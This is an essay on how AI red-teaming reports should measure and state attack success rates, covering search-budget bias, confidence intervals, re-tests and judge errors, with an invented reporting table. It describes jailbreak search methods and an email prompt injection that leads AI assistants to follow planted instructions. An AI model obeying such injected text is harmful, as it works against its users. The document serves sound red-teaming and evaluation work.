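Anthropic replaced the model with Fable 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a prompt injection section in the newer card, too.

The card gives the number of attempts for every test and the source of the attacks, which determines how far each result generalizes. Gray Swan trained the first Shade attacker on the 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models. The result of 31 out of 40 is therefore a fair ASR@200 for those scenarios but probably too high for others. Anthropic makes much the same point when it calls this a deliberately permissive test.

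In the browser test, any luck in the original search came from Opus 4.7's replies, so it doesn't inflate the results for Fable 5.1. It would inflate Opus 4.7's own results in a comparison, which the results table leaves out. For a similar reason, Anthropic no longer reports benchmark results for models that the contest participants attacked.

The tables of attack results have no confidence intervals, although the same card gives them for some other tests. The captions note that the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error, but readers have to calculate that margin themselves. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 7 of 110 against Claude Opus 5. The Wilson intervals are 5% to 16% and 3% to 13%, so the difference is little evidence that either model is safer. The 1.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is based on five successes in 7,124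 runs. If the runs were independent, the interval for the success rate of a single attempt would be about 0.03% to 0.16%.

The coding results come from two models, which is easy to miss. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. In the second, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself succeeded. Those failures don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the filter had already sent the requests that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8. The 57% is a rate for the two models together, not for Fable 5.1 alone. It was also measured without the safeguards that look for injected instructions, which Anthropic runs in many of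 its products. With them, the rate was 12.8%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated red-teaming system succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, with higher rates in tests of agents. That rate could mean that each attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working, or that a few attacks always work and the rest never do. Re-testing the attacks that succeeded would show which is the case.

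### What outside testers publish

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tests three Anthropic models and defines the ASR as confirmed jailbreaks divided by attempts, but the number of prompts in an attempt depends on the attack. For the TAP attack, each of the 7,826 harmful requests counts as one attempt, which is a whole search. With Franco's settings, a search from a single root can send up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts. An attempt with another attack, PAIR, can run to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams, or 96 prompts. An attempt with a persuasive rewording sends only one. All three rates are labeled ASR, although the first two are closer to an ASR@24 and an ASR@96.

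The choice of denominator also affects how models compare. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of all requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, which makes Fable 5 look considerably safer. Among the prompts that each model answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. Both comparisons are legitimate because a filter that blocks a request does protect the public, but the rates for answered prompts are better evidence of how each model behaves when the filter lets an attack through.

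Franco describes the judging in unusual detail. A scoring model flagged possible successes during the search, and five judge models from different companies then evaluated the flagged replies. A reply counted only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. Depending on the attack and the target model, between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged replies met this threshold. The strictest judge rated 20% of them harmful and the most lenient 66.5%, so a report that used only one of these judges could have given a very different ASR.

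In this second reading, the judges reread the old replies, so it corrects false alarms but doesn't re-test the model. It also can't recover harmful replies that the first scoring model missed. This matters when comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, because Franco used a different scoring model in the TAP searches for each. The attacker model was different too, as the paper acknowledges.

Companies that sell protection against attacks have a reason to publish high success rates. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, advertises the leading ASR on frontier models from every provider and says it is the only known benchmark "to achieve ASR" on Gemini 4 Carbon. Taken literally, the second claim means only that at least one attack succeeded, so it needs no correction for selection. The claim to have the leading ASR, however, depends on how many attempts the benchmark and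 its rivals made.

### Findings that someone else can reproduce

The nonprofit OWASP publishes widely used guidance on software security. It describes its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released in October, as an eight-phase method that emphasizes "reproducible findings" and measurable outcomes. In ordinary software testing, a bug is reproducible if following the same steps triggers it again. An attack that works 30% of the time doesn't fit that definition. An engineer who tries to reproduce it may close the ticket on a real weakness, because a single try will fail 70% of the time and three tries will all fail 34% of the time.

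A red team can prevent this by reporting the prompt, its re-test rate, and the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. That number is 9 for an attack that succeeds 30% of the time and 29 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. A second team has reproduced the finding if its success rate is consistent with the first team's interval, even if most of its attempts fail.

To reproduce the success rate of a whole attack procedure, another team would need the procedure's settings, the attacker model and the budget, not just the winning prompt. Its run would find different prompts. If the team also uses new goals, it should compare its result with the wider interval, which covers a larger population of goals and not only those originally tested. NIST's February 2026 report makes the same distinction for benchmarks.

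### Two equal models, two search budgets

Suppose a company tests two equally vulnerable models. For both, the true success rates of candidate attacks follow the Beta(1,9) distribution. The company tries 200 candidates on model A and 20 on model B, with five draws per candidate, and reports the best candidate for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 200 | 20 |
| Total draws | 1,000 | 100 |
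| Winner's average search score | 74% | 49% |
| Winner's average true rate | 31% | 23% |

Model A's winner scores higher 79% of the time and lower 4% of the time. Anyone who sees only the two scores will almost always conclude that A is less safe or that the models are equally safe, and will rarely make the opposite mistake of concluding that A is safer.

A re-test removes most of the gap between the search scores, which averages about 25 points. The remaining 8 or 9 points are a real difference between the two winning prompts. The prompt found for A works more often because the company looked at ten times as many candidates. An unbiased re-test will therefore still make A look worse, so the report has to state the search effort even if every success rate in it is correct.

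If the search on A used a fixed list of prompts, the company can make a fair comparison without starting again. It can take the first 20 candidates tried on A, find the winner among those, and re-test that prompt and B's winner on fresh draws. Both prompts will then have an average true rate of 23%. The same method works for an adaptive search if the company uses the best prompt that A's search had found when it reached B's budget.

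If safety reports don't correct attack success rates for how hard the testers searched for attacks, the company that tests its model most thoroughly publishes the highest rate. A developer could then make its model look safer by searching less, and customers who chose the model with the lower rate would reward it for doing so.

Search effort includes more than the number of attempts. Shade had trained on the test scenarios before its 200 attempts began, and that training made the attempts more effective. A report should therefore describe the attacker model, any earlier tuning and any human help, even when these are hard to express as a number of attempts.

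### A table and a paragraph to copy

The following entries are for an invented test of a "Model X". The search is for the best prompt for one goal, while the last four rows are for a simpler procedure tested on 100 other goals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, version of November 3, 2026, public service with standard filters, temperature 1; no other model answered |
| Success criterion | The reply gives real help with the harmful request |
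| Search budget | 1 goal, 200 prompts, 5 draws each; an attacker model wrote the prompts without seeing any replies |
| Selection rule | Most replies flagged by the judge model; ties broken at random |
| Search score (used for selection, not an estimate) | 4 of 5 |
| Re-test of the frozen prompt | 30 of 100 replies harmful: 30% (95% interval 22% to 40%) |
| Judge errors in the re-test | 4 of 33 flagged replies were harmless; 1 of 67 unflagged replies was harmful |
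| Procedure | 100 other goals, 50 prompts per goal, each sent once |
| ASR@1 | 310 of 5,000 replies: 6.2% (interval for new goals 4% to 9%) |
| ASR@50 | 46 of 100 goals: 46% (interval for new goals 37% to 56%) |
| Judge errors in the procedure | 85 of 395 flagged replies were harmless; readers found no harmful reply in a random 200 of the rest |

In the body of the report, this could become:

> The red team tested the November 3 version of Model X with its standard filters on. For one harmful request, it tried 200 prompts five times each and kept the one with the highest score, 4 out of 5. That score exaggerates how often the prompt works, because the team chose the prompt for it. The team then tried the same prompt 100 more times. People read all 100 replies and judged 30 harmful (95% interval 22% to 40%). The team also made 50 attempts at each of 100 other requests, each with a new prompt.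 Single attempts succeeded 6.2% of the time, and at least one attempt succeeded for 46 of the 100 requests (interval for similar requests 37% to 56%). People confirmed every success. They also read 200 of the replies that the judge model did not flag and found no harmful ones, but the judge may still have missed some, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

The example includes its last sentence because finding no harmful replies in a sample of 200 is still consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, or about 70 harmful replies among the 4,605 unflagged ones. These could raise ASR@50 by several points or more if they were spread over many goals, but would not change it if they all belonged to goals already counted as successes.

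If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "The best of 200 prompts worked in 30 of 100 new attempts, and when each of 100 other requests was tried 50 times, at least one attempt succeeded for 46 of them." This leaves out the search score, which would mislead readers without an explanation.

The team can also publish the number of attempts and confirmed successes for each goal in an appendix. Other researchers could then use the finite-sample formula to calculate the ASR for any number of attempts up to 50, and compare it with the ASR from a test that used, say, 20 attempts. The counts contain no information about how the attacks work, so the team can publish them even if it has to keep the prompts secret.

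### Is it safer to overstate the risk?

Some people will object to correcting an inflated success rate because they see it as a useful safety margin. If a safety report puts an attack's success rate at 80% when it is really 30%, the developer may spend too much on defending against the attack, but if the report understates the rate, people may get hurt.

The objection is right when the only decision is whether to fix a weakness. For an attack that could help someone build a weapon, one confirmed success may be reason enough, and nobody should wait for a precise rate. But selection bias makes a poor safety margin, because its size depends on how the team searched, not on how dangerous the attack is. A cautious developer can plan for the upper end of the re-test interval, or for an attacker who makes thousands of attempts. These choices are visible, and the developer can make them stricter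 where more is at stake.

Overstating the risk can also make people less safe, because an inflated success rate can make a useless or harmful patch look effective. Suppose a red team gives a developer 20 attacks that each succeeded in 4 out of 5 attempts. In the Beta(1,9) example, such attacks work a third of the time on average. If the developer patches the model in a way that has no effect on these attacks and runs them again, the measured success rate will fall from 80% to about 33%. Even if the patch makes the model worse and raises the attacks' true success rate to 40%, the developer will see a fall from 80% to about 40%.

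Retesting old prompts exaggerates the effect of a new defense even more if the search stopped at the first success, because the old score is then 100%. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful text prompts again, the prompts worked about 30% of the time, though the models had not changed. A developer who installed a new defense between the two measurements could easily have attributed the whole drop to it.

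To avoid this, the developer should run the attacks on both versions at the same time, with fresh draws for each. With 50 draws per attack on each version, the margin of error for the difference in the 20 attacks' average success rate is about 4 points. An ineffective patch will then usually show little or no improvement.

A real drop in the success rate of the 20 old attacks doesn't prove that the model is safer in general, because the patch may block only those prompts and close copies of them. To find out, the team has to repeat the whole search on the new version with the same budget and compare the two ASR@N figures.

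OpenAI cites offline tests and a program to test for and fix jailbreaks as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, while Sol refused 59%. Luck in choosing the attacks is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If OpenAI had kept only the attacks that worked on Sol and scored Sol on the same replies it used to select them, Sol's refusal rate would have been zero. But if OpenAI developed the attacks on Sol or earlier models, they may work less well on Astra, and a new search aimed at Astra could find more effective attacks.

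Inflated scores can also lead developers to fix the wrong things. In the example of 200 equal attacks, a developer who blocks the ten with the highest scores leaves 190 that are just as effective. A developer who knew that the scores differed only by luck would look for what the attacks have in common instead of fixing them one by one. If an attack on a minor weakness succeeds in 4 of 5 draws and an attack on a serious one succeeds in 35 of 100, engineers may focus on the minor weakness, although the two could be equally easy to exploit.

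### When a low rate hides a weakness

Conversely, developers could use the correction to play down a risk. A company could report that an attack works on only 0.3% of attempts and imply that the problem is solved.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports attack success both per attempt and per scenario, so readers can choose the figure that fits the attacker they are worried about. In the first coding test, with the model's extended thinking turned on, the attacker Shade succeeded on 0.3% of its attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios.

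An attack with a low success rate can also do a lot of damage when it reaches many people. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for AI assistants to read it. If the email works 0.3% of the time, about three assistants will follow its instructions. If it is the best prompt from a long search and works 30% of the time, about 300 will. The re-test rate is the right number for this attacker because he uses one fixed prompt on many targets.

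Reporting both rates makes each harder to misuse. The developer can't present the 6.2% for Model X as proof of safety when the next line gives 46% within 50 attempts. A critic, or a company selling a defense, can't treat the 46% as the chance that a single message succeeds. The number of attempts still has to be realistic. If the developer stops at five when attackers can easily make 500, the report will understate the risk even though both rates are correct.
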